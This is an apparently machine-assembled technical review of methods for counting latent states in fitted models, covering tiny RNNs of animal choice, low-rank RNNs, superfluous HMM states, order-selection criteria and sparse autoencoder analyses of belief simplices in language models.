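The score stops improving at the correct number of units each time, but the two units matched the agent's own variables only for Q-learning. In the other cases each unit mixed several quantities, which does not affect the count. For the rats choosing between two options, adding a second unit raised the score by 2.16 points, and adding a third raised it by 0.34. The scores of larger networks then fluctuated, with the highest at 13 units, so there was no clear point at which to stop adding units.

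Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, turned this approach into a formal estimate. They divide each animal's choices into ten parts and hold out each part in turn for testing. Of the other nine parts, they use eight to train the weights and one to choose settings such as the penalty on recurrent weights, the length of training and the best of three random seeds. The estimated dimensionality is the number of units *d* that meets two conditions:

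- A network with *d* units predicts significantly better than every smaller network, by a *t*-test at the 5 per cent level across the ten test parts.
- No larger network improves significantly on all the networks smaller than itself.

For simulated agents, the best network had the same number of dimensions as the agent and predicted as well as the agent's own model. For most animals in two simple reward tasks, the dimensionality was one or two, and for mice in a harder task it ranged from one to four.

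A significance test can detect smaller improvements when more of an animal's choices are recorded, so the estimate can rise even though the animal has not changed. Ji-An and colleagues note that too little data or a very slow latent can make the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high, because a GRU may need several units to reproduce one latent with strongly nonlinear dynamics. In one-unit networks, units with separate weights for each kind of input consistently predicted the animals' choices better than ordinary units, but this advantage disappeared in networks with two or more units.

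Each person made only 150 to 200 choices, so the researchers first trained a large teacher network on everyone's data. They then trained a small student network for each person to match the teacher's probabilities rather than the person's choices. In a test on one mouse, student networks trained on 350 choices beat the best conventional model, while networks trained directly on the choices needed 3,000 to do so. This is encouraging for work on sequence models, where the experimenter can read the exact probabilities.

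The student networks for human participants predicted best with 5 to 20 units. That range may partly reflect the size of the teacher, which has 20 hidden units, since a student of the same design never needs more than 20 to copy it.

Ji-An and colleagues also examined an artificial network trained to maximise rewards in a two-stage task. They plotted the change in its preference at each step against its current preference. If the state were a single number that fixed the preference, each kind of input would produce one curve. The plot resembled that of an ideal observer who tracks one number, but each curve was split into several parallel lines. The network's next preference therefore depended on something in its history besides its current preference. The split is small, so a test based on prediction alone could easily miss it.

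### Low-rank recurrent networks

A recurrent network can have many units but a small state if its matrix of recurrent weights has low rank. In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) write the matrix as $MN^\top$, where *M* and *N* each have *R* columns. If the starting point and the noise lie in the space spanned by the columns of *M*, the activity stays in that space, and *R* numbers describe it completely.

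A rank-two teacher network was trained to oscillate, and a student network was fitted to its activity after noise was added. The student recovered the oscillation and the amount of randomness in it. The method also recovered a ring with eight stable points from a teacher that remembered one of eight angles. These tests show that the method can recover the dynamics of a small state, but they do not test whether it can find the number of latent variables, because the teacher's rank was known.

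A model can fit noise as state. With the same method, Pals and colleagues used only three latents to match the accuracy of an earlier model with 16 on recordings of electrical brain activity from 64 channels. The earlier model had no randomness in its updates, and Pals and colleagues suggest that it needed complex, chaotic dynamics to imitate variation that their model treats as random. The number of latents therefore depends on whether the fitted model can represent randomness in another way.

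The rank of the weights is also not always the size of the state. Valente, Ostojic and Pillow (2021), in *Probing the relationship between linear dynamical systems and low-rank recurrent neural network models*, studied linear networks with noise in every unit:

$$y_{t+1}=MN^\top y_t+\epsilon_t$$

They proved that an equivalent linear system with a hidden state may need up to 2*R* latents. The columns of *M* determine where past activity reappears, while those of *N* determine which activity, including noise, affects the next step. If these two sets of directions do not overlap, the hidden state has to include both.

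The larger number comes from requiring observation noise to be independent of state noise. For prediction alone, the *R* numbers in $N^\top y_t$ are enough, because the next activity depends on the past only through them. A correctly fitted model can therefore have twice as many latents as the predictive state has coordinates.

Penalties can target relations between latents as well as their number. In *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics and Connectivity*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the latents into groups and penalise statistical dependence between groups. They simulated two independent systems with three latents each and mixed them into 20 observed channels. Networks with and without the penalty reconstructed the channels about equally well (R² of about 0.85), but dependence between groups measured about 0.13 with the penalty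 and 0.86 without it, compared with 0.1 for the true latents. In the main test, they gave the model the correct group sizes. They report that if the groups are larger than necessary, the surplus dimensions become dummies.

### Superfluous dynamics

*When predict can also explain* (Dabholkar and Barak, 2024) shows that a model can predict held-out data almost perfectly and still contain dynamics that the true process lacks. This is a more basic weakness of choosing a model by its predictions on such data.

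The teacher was an HMM with four states that follow one another in a slightly noisy cycle. Each state gives every simulated neuron its own probability of firing. The students were 400 HMMs with 4 to 15 states, trained on data from this teacher. All of them scored well on co-smoothing, a test in which a student infers its states from some of the neurons and then predicts the activity of the others.

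They then used regression to predict the teacher's states from each student's, and vice versa. The teacher's states were easy to recover from any student, and easier from students with better scores. Recovering a student's states from the teacher's was easy for some students and hard for others, with little relation to the score. Predicting the teacher's states well from a student's therefore showed that the student contained the true states, but did not rule out extra ones.

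Two of the students illustrate the difference. One had ten states but always started inside a cycle of four and seldom visited the rest. The other had eight states, including the cycle, but many of its sequences began in a separate branch that led into the cycle. The states in the branch had the same firing probabilities as states in the cycle, so starting there did not affect the predictions.

A penalty might have removed that branch, but not all penalties discourage duplicate latents. If two latents are identical, an absolute-value penalty on their output weights is the same whether one has a weight of 1 or both have a weight of ½, so it doesn't favour the smaller model. A penalty on the information the latents carry does favour using one. If two noisy copies each have a signal variance nine times their noise variance, the penalty is 2.30 nats for the two channels together, compared with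 1.47 nats for a single channel with the same combined precision.

### The few-shot test

Dabholkar and Barak propose a second test to apply to models that already predict well.

1. Train the model as usual, then freeze the part that infers its latents.
2. Take a set of neurons that played no part in training.
3. Using only a few trials, fit a new readout from the latents to these neurons.
4. Measure how well this readout predicts the same neurons on other trials, and average over many small sets of trials.

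A model with duplicate states learns the same firing probability several times, with less data each time. Suppose a neuron fires with the same probability at two time steps. A good model pools both steps, so *k* trials give it 2*k* observations. A bad model uses a different state for each step, so it has *k* observations per state. The expected loss from estimation errors is about 1/(2*k*) for the good model and 1/*k* for the bad one. The difference is 0.083 nats with six trials, but only 0.005 with 100.

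Among students whose ordinary score was within 0.001 of the teacher's, the six-trial score closely tracked the amount of superfluous dynamics. This is strong evidence that the test works on small HMMs.

Real recordings have no teacher to compare against, so Dabholkar and Barak trained many models on activity from monkeys solving a maze task and predicted each model's latents from those of every other model. If all the models contain the true latents but differ in their extra ones, the latents of the model with the fewest extras should be the easiest to predict. This measure agreed with the few-shot test but not with the ordinary score. It would miss any superfluous dynamics that all the models share.

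The number of trials has to suit the data. With too many, the models' scores no longer differ, and with too few, the scores depend mostly on chance. For the real recordings, Dabholkar and Barak chose both this number and the strength of the readout's penalty so that the scores would separate the models, and they tested only one data set.

The test also ranks models without giving a number of states, and it can rank a model with too few states above the correct one. Suppose two real states are equally common, and a neuron fires with probability 0.5 in one and 0.6 in the other. Treating them as one state lowers the expected score by about 0.005 nats per observation. Estimating a second probability from *n* observations lowers it by about 1/(2*n*) nats per observation. With fewer than about 100 observations, the model that merges the states is therefore expected to score better.

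Using a trained sequence model's exact outputs removes the sampling noise from this calculation. If a new output is a linear function of the latents, fitting it exactly takes as many contexts as there are linearly independent latents. A model with superfluous latents would still need more examples, so a version of the test could apply to a network's probabilities or logits.

### Surplus states in hidden Markov models

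The same problem arises in discrete form in HMMs. In *Model Order Selection for Overparameterized Hidden Markov Models*, Khalil and Leung (2026) report that extra states can be hardly ever occupied, split one real state among them, or duplicate the behaviour of an existing state.

Their method starts from the share of time $p_i$ that the model spends in each state. The formula $1/\sum p_i^2$, the same as the participation ratio, gives the effective number of states. They then reduce this number for states with similar behaviour:

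$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,S_{ij}}$$

The similarity $S_{ij}$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how alike two states are in what they emit and where they lead. If a model spends equal time in four states, two of which behave identically, and every other pair has similarity 0, accounting for similarity lowers the effective number of states from 4 to 2.67. Merging the two identical states leaves it at 2.67.

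That value is still not three, because the formula gives less weight to states with small shares. A real but rare state adds almost nothing to the effective number. Three distinct states that take up 49.5, 49.5 and 1 per cent of the time give an effective number of only 2.04.

Khalil and Leung therefore fit HMMs of many sizes, plot the effective number of states against the nominal number, and look for the point where the curve becomes less steep, rather than taking the effective number itself as the answer. They repeat this with different weights on emissions and transitions, and choose the breakpoint that stays the same over the widest range of weights. On trading data for Microsoft shares, the method selected 15 states, while BIC selected 30, the largest size they tried. The true number is unknown, and may not exist for a financial market, so the smaller answer is not necessarily better.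 Khalil and Leung also say that compressing a whole model into one number is an important limitation.

Criteria such as BIC can select too many states when the model of the observations is wrong. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) simulated two-state processes and broke one assumption of the standard HMM at a time, for example by adding outliers, using the wrong family of distributions, letting individuals differ, or changing the pattern of time spent in a state. AIC and BIC often chose more than two states, because the extra states absorbed the structure that the model left out. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) adds that nobody has derived a theoretical justification for using either criterion to choose the number of states in an HMM.

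A third criterion, the integrated completed likelihood, scores the observations together with the most probable sequence of states. In simulations by Pohle and colleagues, it was much less likely to add states. Because it favours states with clearly different observations, it can choose too few when real states overlap.

Whether an extra state is a mistake depends on what the count is for. Suppose an animal has a single behaviour, but its step lengths cluster around two values and each step is independent of the last. An HMM with one bell-shaped distribution per state needs two states to fit the two clusters. Both states give the same distribution over later steps, so the process has Hankel rank one and the second state is not part of the predictive state.

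Now suppose the animal alternates between resting and walking for exactly three steps each. A standard HMM needs six states, because it has to track how long the current behaviour has lasted. For prediction, this elapsed time is a real part of the state, and a network trained on these sequences would have to track it too. An ecologist who wants to count behaviours, however, would call six an overestimate.

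HMMs for text avoid the first problem if each state can have any distribution over the tokens, but they can still have the wrong kind of state. No finite HMM can generate the data from the Bloch Walk, so a good selection criterion should keep choosing more states as the sample grows. *Are Information criteria good enough to choose the right the number of regimes in Hidden Markov Models?* (2023) points out that the model with the lowest score need not be correct, and compares these criteria with tests of whether the chosen model fits the data at all.

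## Counting states with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has thousands or even millions of latents, compared with a few dozen at most in the overcomplete models of the previous section. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction matches one thing the network represents. But an SAE can reconstruct a belief triangle perfectly with almost any number of directions, so the number of directions is not a reliable estimate of how many things the network tracks.

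### Encoder, dictionary and objective

The encoder turns an activation vector *a* into a list of latents *f*, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}f+b$$

Here *b* and *c* are trained offsets, and σ is usually a rectified linear unit, which sets negative values to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. Training minimises

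$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

with every dictionary direction fixed at length one, since otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions.

The penalty has the same absolute-value form as before, but it applies to each context separately. Each context may use only a few latents, but these can differ between contexts, so the penalty does not by itself keep the total number in use small.

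Other designs control sparsity directly. TopK keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the rest to zero, BatchTopK fixes the average number kept over a batch of contexts, and JumpReLU gives each latent its own trained threshold. Researchers call the average number of active latents L0.

The experimenter chooses the dictionary's size before training and sets L0 either directly or through λ, so neither number estimates how many latent states the model tracks.

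### A dictionary for the belief triangle

Suppose a layer stores only the belief triangle of Mess3, with the offset *b* at its centre. Three dictionary directions, one towards each corner, can produce every belief, because each point is a positive combination of the two nearest corner directions. The dictionary would then have as many directions as the process has states.

The penalty favours a larger dictionary. A point at distance 1 from the centre, halfway between two corner directions, requires a value of 1 from each of the two latents, so the penalty is 2λ. Adding a fourth direction that points at it would halve the penalty. The table shows the effect of spacing more directions evenly around the plane, for points at distance 1.

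| Directions | Average sum of latents, exact reconstruction | Largest error with one active latent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 1.02 | 0.26 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.13 |

Both columns keep improving after three directions. Covering a continuous shape with many latents, each responsible for one region, is called tiling.

These figures assume that the encoder always finds the combination of latents with the lowest sparsity penalty, but a simple encoder cannot always do this. A latent with a rectified linear unit is active on one side of a straight line. Such a line can separate a short arc from the rest of a circle, but in a filled triangle it leaves out points that lie in the same direction but closer to the centre.

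This may explain a result in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025). On a circle, the SAEs kept improving slightly as the dictionary grew to dozens of latents. On hollow spheres in higher dimensions, they kept improving beyond 10,000 latents. But when the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for the positive direction and one for the negative. For a belief triangle that would be four latents, which matches neither its two dimensions nor its three states.

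TopK ranks the latents against each other, so one latent can rank highest throughout a wedge of the triangle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that TopK latents divide a shape by angle, while latents trained with the absolute-value penalty divide it along straight lines. A TopK dictionary could therefore tile even a filled triangle.

An SAE could instead give each state a latent whose activation equals that state's probability, which would be ideal for counting. But Mess3 never rules out any state completely, so all three latents would be active in every context. SAEs are poorly suited to this because, according to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), they generally fail to recover all the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

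### Larger dictionaries and split features

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested whether this ever stops, using dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents on networks with 64 hidden units trained on three parity tasks of four bits each. With a penalty strength of 0.1 or more, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept rising, and at 10 the penalty suppressed the features entirely. Even so, the paper warns that absolute counts depend on the SAE's configuration and recommends comparing only networks analysed in the same way.

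Splitting can also use up latents that rarer features need. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was a continuous shape on which each extra latent helped a little, and every other feature needed one latent. A dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features, because most of the latents went to that shape. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. If real SAEs did, many pairs of dictionary directions should be nearly parallel, but dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B contained few such pairs.

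Bhalla and colleagues looked for splitting in Llama-3.1-8B with five SAE designs. The SAEs needed many more latents to reconstruct a shape, such as the cycle of weekdays, than the shape has dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. A count of these latents would therefore depend more on decimal notation than on the number of variables in the model.

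In their synthetic test, the sparsity setting changed how the latents represented each shape. They mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions and trained dictionaries of 512 latents. With about four active latents, a small fixed group of latents could reconstruct each shape. With fewer active latents, the shapes broke into patches, and with more, many redundant latents shared each shape.

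### The wrong number of active latents

A wrong L0 also changes what the individual latents represent. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, an SAE mixed some of the features, and with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

The mixtures reconstruct the activations better than the correct features do, so they are not a failure of training. With five active latents, the learned dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. Choosing the dictionary with the lower error would therefore select the wrong one. In a smaller test with two features active on average, training with L0 set to 1.8 moved an SAE away from the correct solution even when it started there.

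One proposed method estimates the correct L0 from the average absolute cosine between pairs of dictionary directions, since latents that mix the same features point in similar directions. On the 50-feature data, this average was lowest at an L0 of 11. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and simple classifiers based on a few latents also performed best near that value. Many published SAEs have an L0 under 100. For one Gemma layer, the average was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the method is better at ruling out low values than at selecting one. Even an exact L0 would be the number of features active at a typical token, including features for spelling, grammar and topic, rather than the number of states in a hidden process.

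### Dictionaries trained on known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic activations that combined 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They set the SAEs to match, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAE designs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and TopK recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, so an SAE that reconstructs activations well could easily miss a latent state that seldom occurs.

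When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, but BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200. A dictionary can therefore have exactly as many entries as there are features and still miss almost all of them.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark that adds correlated features and hierarchies, such as a "dog" feature that must be active before "golden retriever" can be. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents on it, because they expect real language models to have more features than any SAE has latents. They scored each latent as a detector of its closest feature, using F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences it detects. The best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88. Classifiers trained with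 the true labels reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to separate.

Standard quality scores do not detect the problem on real models. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while keeping either the dictionary directions or the encoder weights at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72.

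A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also does not necessarily help when the number of states is known. X used *k*-means, which groups points around *k* centres, to divide a transformer's activations into four clusters for a four-state HMM. Adding an SAE with 128 latents did not improve the estimated transition probabilities.

### Grouping latents and fitting corners

If an SAE splits a belief triangle among many latents, we can group those latents and measure the shape they form together. Levinson tried this on Gemma-2-9B, using a published dictionary of 16,384 latents for layer 20.

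1. Sort the dictionary directions into 512 groups, so that each group lies close to a low-dimensional subspace. The method resembles *k*-means with subspaces in place of centres. Repeat with 768 groups.
2. At every token where a group is active, add up the contributions of its latents alone. This produces a cloud of points for each group.
3. Fit a simplex to the cloud with a neural network called AANet, which describes each point as a mixture of *K* corners. The mixture coordinates are positive and add up to one, like the probabilities in a belief.
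4. Repeat the fit for *K* from 2 to 7, plot the error, and take the elbow as the number of corners.

Groups with two corners do not count as candidates, because a line segment is no different from an ordinary single direction.

The first step depends on the dictionary's directions, which may not show which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature and found that the cosines between directions did not separate the three sets, but statistics on which latents are active together did. Subspace clustering is better than cosines here because it can group four latents that lie in one plane, even if some are at right angles. But if an SAE captures a plane with just two latents, their directions can't show whether they belong together, because any two directions span a plane. The repair therefore works best on shapes that the SAE has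 split among more latents than are needed to span them.

Levinson's dictionary also had an average L0 of about 68, well below the 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found was right for the smaller Gemma-2-2B. If the larger model also needs an L0 near 200, many of the dictionary's latents mix features before the grouping begins.

### The control with five known processes

Levinson tested the method on a small transformer trained on three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks in parallel, like the five-process network described earlier. The dictionaries used TopK and had 256 latents. With 12 active latents and six groups, five groups each matched a different process and the sixth was noise. A linear regression from each group to the true predictive vectors gave R² values of 0.89, 0.72 and 0.31 for the Mess3 processes and 0.55 and 0.58 for the Bloch Walks, a mean of 0.61.

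Recovering all five processes is a real success, since every token mixes symbols from all of them. But these figures come from the best setting across 13 sparsity levels and several layers, and finding that setting requires the true predictive vectors, which do not exist for a language model. The number of groups was also close to the number of processes, and the right number of groups for Gemma is unknown.

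For the groups that matched Mess3, the elbow was consistently at three corners, the correct number. Levinson doesn't report elbow results for the Bloch Walks, which would have been a harder test because their states fill a disc, which has no corners. AANet's decoder is nonlinear, so it could bend a triangle into a disc and fit it well with *K* = 3. An elbow at three may therefore mean only that the points vary in two dimensions.

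### Thirteen candidates in Gemma-2-9B

Levinson selected 13 groups of 4 to 26 latents. The elbow was at three corners for eleven of the groups and at four for the other two. Levinson also divided the latents at random into groups with the same range of sizes, and three of these null groups passed the same geometric screening. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 in favour of the real groups would happen about 1 per cent of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the clustering finds low-dimensional groups, but not that the groups represent beliefs.

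The main test is whether the mixture coordinates predict the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent in the group. Levinson argues that if the latents merely tile a region, the best one should do as well as the mixture. Levinson compared the two on the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities varied most, first for contexts near the corners of the simplex and then for contexts inside it.

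| Group | Latents | Mixture wins near corners | Mixture wins inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% |
| Null 768_310 | 17 | 22% | 0% |
| Null 512_345 | 47 | 6% | 0% |
| Null 512_138 | 51 | 0% | 0% |

Five of the 13 real groups passed at least one version of the test. None of the null groups passed any version, although one caption in the paper describes a null group as passing.

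Five real groups passed the test and no null groups did. Levinson calls this the central finding, but three null groups are too few to support it. If passing were unrelated to whether a group was real, five passes among the 16 groups would all fall on real groups 29 per cent of the time. Two of the null groups were also about twice the size of the largest real group, which made the test harder for them to pass because the best single latent was chosen from more candidates.

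The comparison also favours the mixture, because three coordinates that add up to one contain two free numbers, while a latent is a single number. Suppose a token's log-probability is the sum of two unrelated features of equal variance. Either feature alone explains half of the variance, and a pair of coordinates that carries both explains all of it, even though no belief is involved. Comparing the mixture with the best pair of latents would be fairer.

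Levinson also added the direction towards a chosen corner to the model's activations and had a second language model judge whether the continuation matched that corner's description. Eight real groups had corners distinct enough to test. They scored between 0.118 and 0.419, and the null groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358. Only one real group, 768_596, scored higher than every null group.

That group is also the only one to pass the prediction test and steer well, but it is a weak example of a three-state belief. Its corners seem to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person text. The judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in unaltered text, although that corner had 8,258 of the 10,536 contexts near a corner. Each corner also depended almost entirely on one latent, and the automatic label for the first-person corner's latent is references to non-profit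 organisations and charitable donations. Inside the triangle, where a belief would be a mixture of the three states, the coordinates predicted nothing (an average R² of −0.003, against 0.093 for the best latent). The group could equally well be three separate features, only two of which have a recognisable meaning.

### The elbow as a count of states

We would also expect an elbow at three if the error fell smoothly, with no corner. Suppose the error falls as 1/*K*. For *K* from 2 to 7 it is 0.50, 0.33, 0.25, 0.20, 0.17 and 0.14, and the sharpest bend is at three. If the range started at 1, the sharpest bend would be at two, and if it started at 3, it would be at four. For this curve, the elbow is always the second value tried. In Levinson's range that value is three, which is the elbow in 11 of the 13 groups. The control used a range of 2 to 5, so its elbow could only be at three or four.

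*Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) shows the same weakness in clustering. Evenly spread data without clusters produced an elbow plot much like that of three clear clusters. For three overlapping clusters, one automatic rule chose three when the range of cluster counts tried ended at 10, and six when it ended at 25.

Noise can also move the elbow. In a hypothetical example, beliefs about four states fill a tetrahedron, with variances of 10, 10 and 1 along its three directions. Seven other directions each contain noise of variance *s*, and we assume that a fit with *K* corners removes the *K* − 1 strongest directions.

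| Corners *K* | Error, *s* = 0.001 | Error, *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.007 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 1.007 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 2.0 |

On an ordinary plot, the elbow is at three in both columns, so it misses the fourth state. On a logarithmic plot, the elbow is at four when there is little noise but at three when *s* is 0.5, even though the weakest real direction is still twice as strong as any noise direction.

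Randomness in the process itself can be just as harmful. When X made the tokens of the four-state HMM less informative, the error in the recovered transition probabilities rose from 0.114 to 0.360, about the error obtained with random labels. This happened even though X had supplied the correct number of clusters and used the true states to match clusters to states.

A stronger control for the elbow would include processes with different numbers of corners, to check that the estimate changes with the true number. Jerpelea's language model, trained on prose with a planted eight-state variable, would be a realistic case. A search that ends at seven corners could not find all eight states, and detecting an elbow at eight would require fits with at least nine corners.
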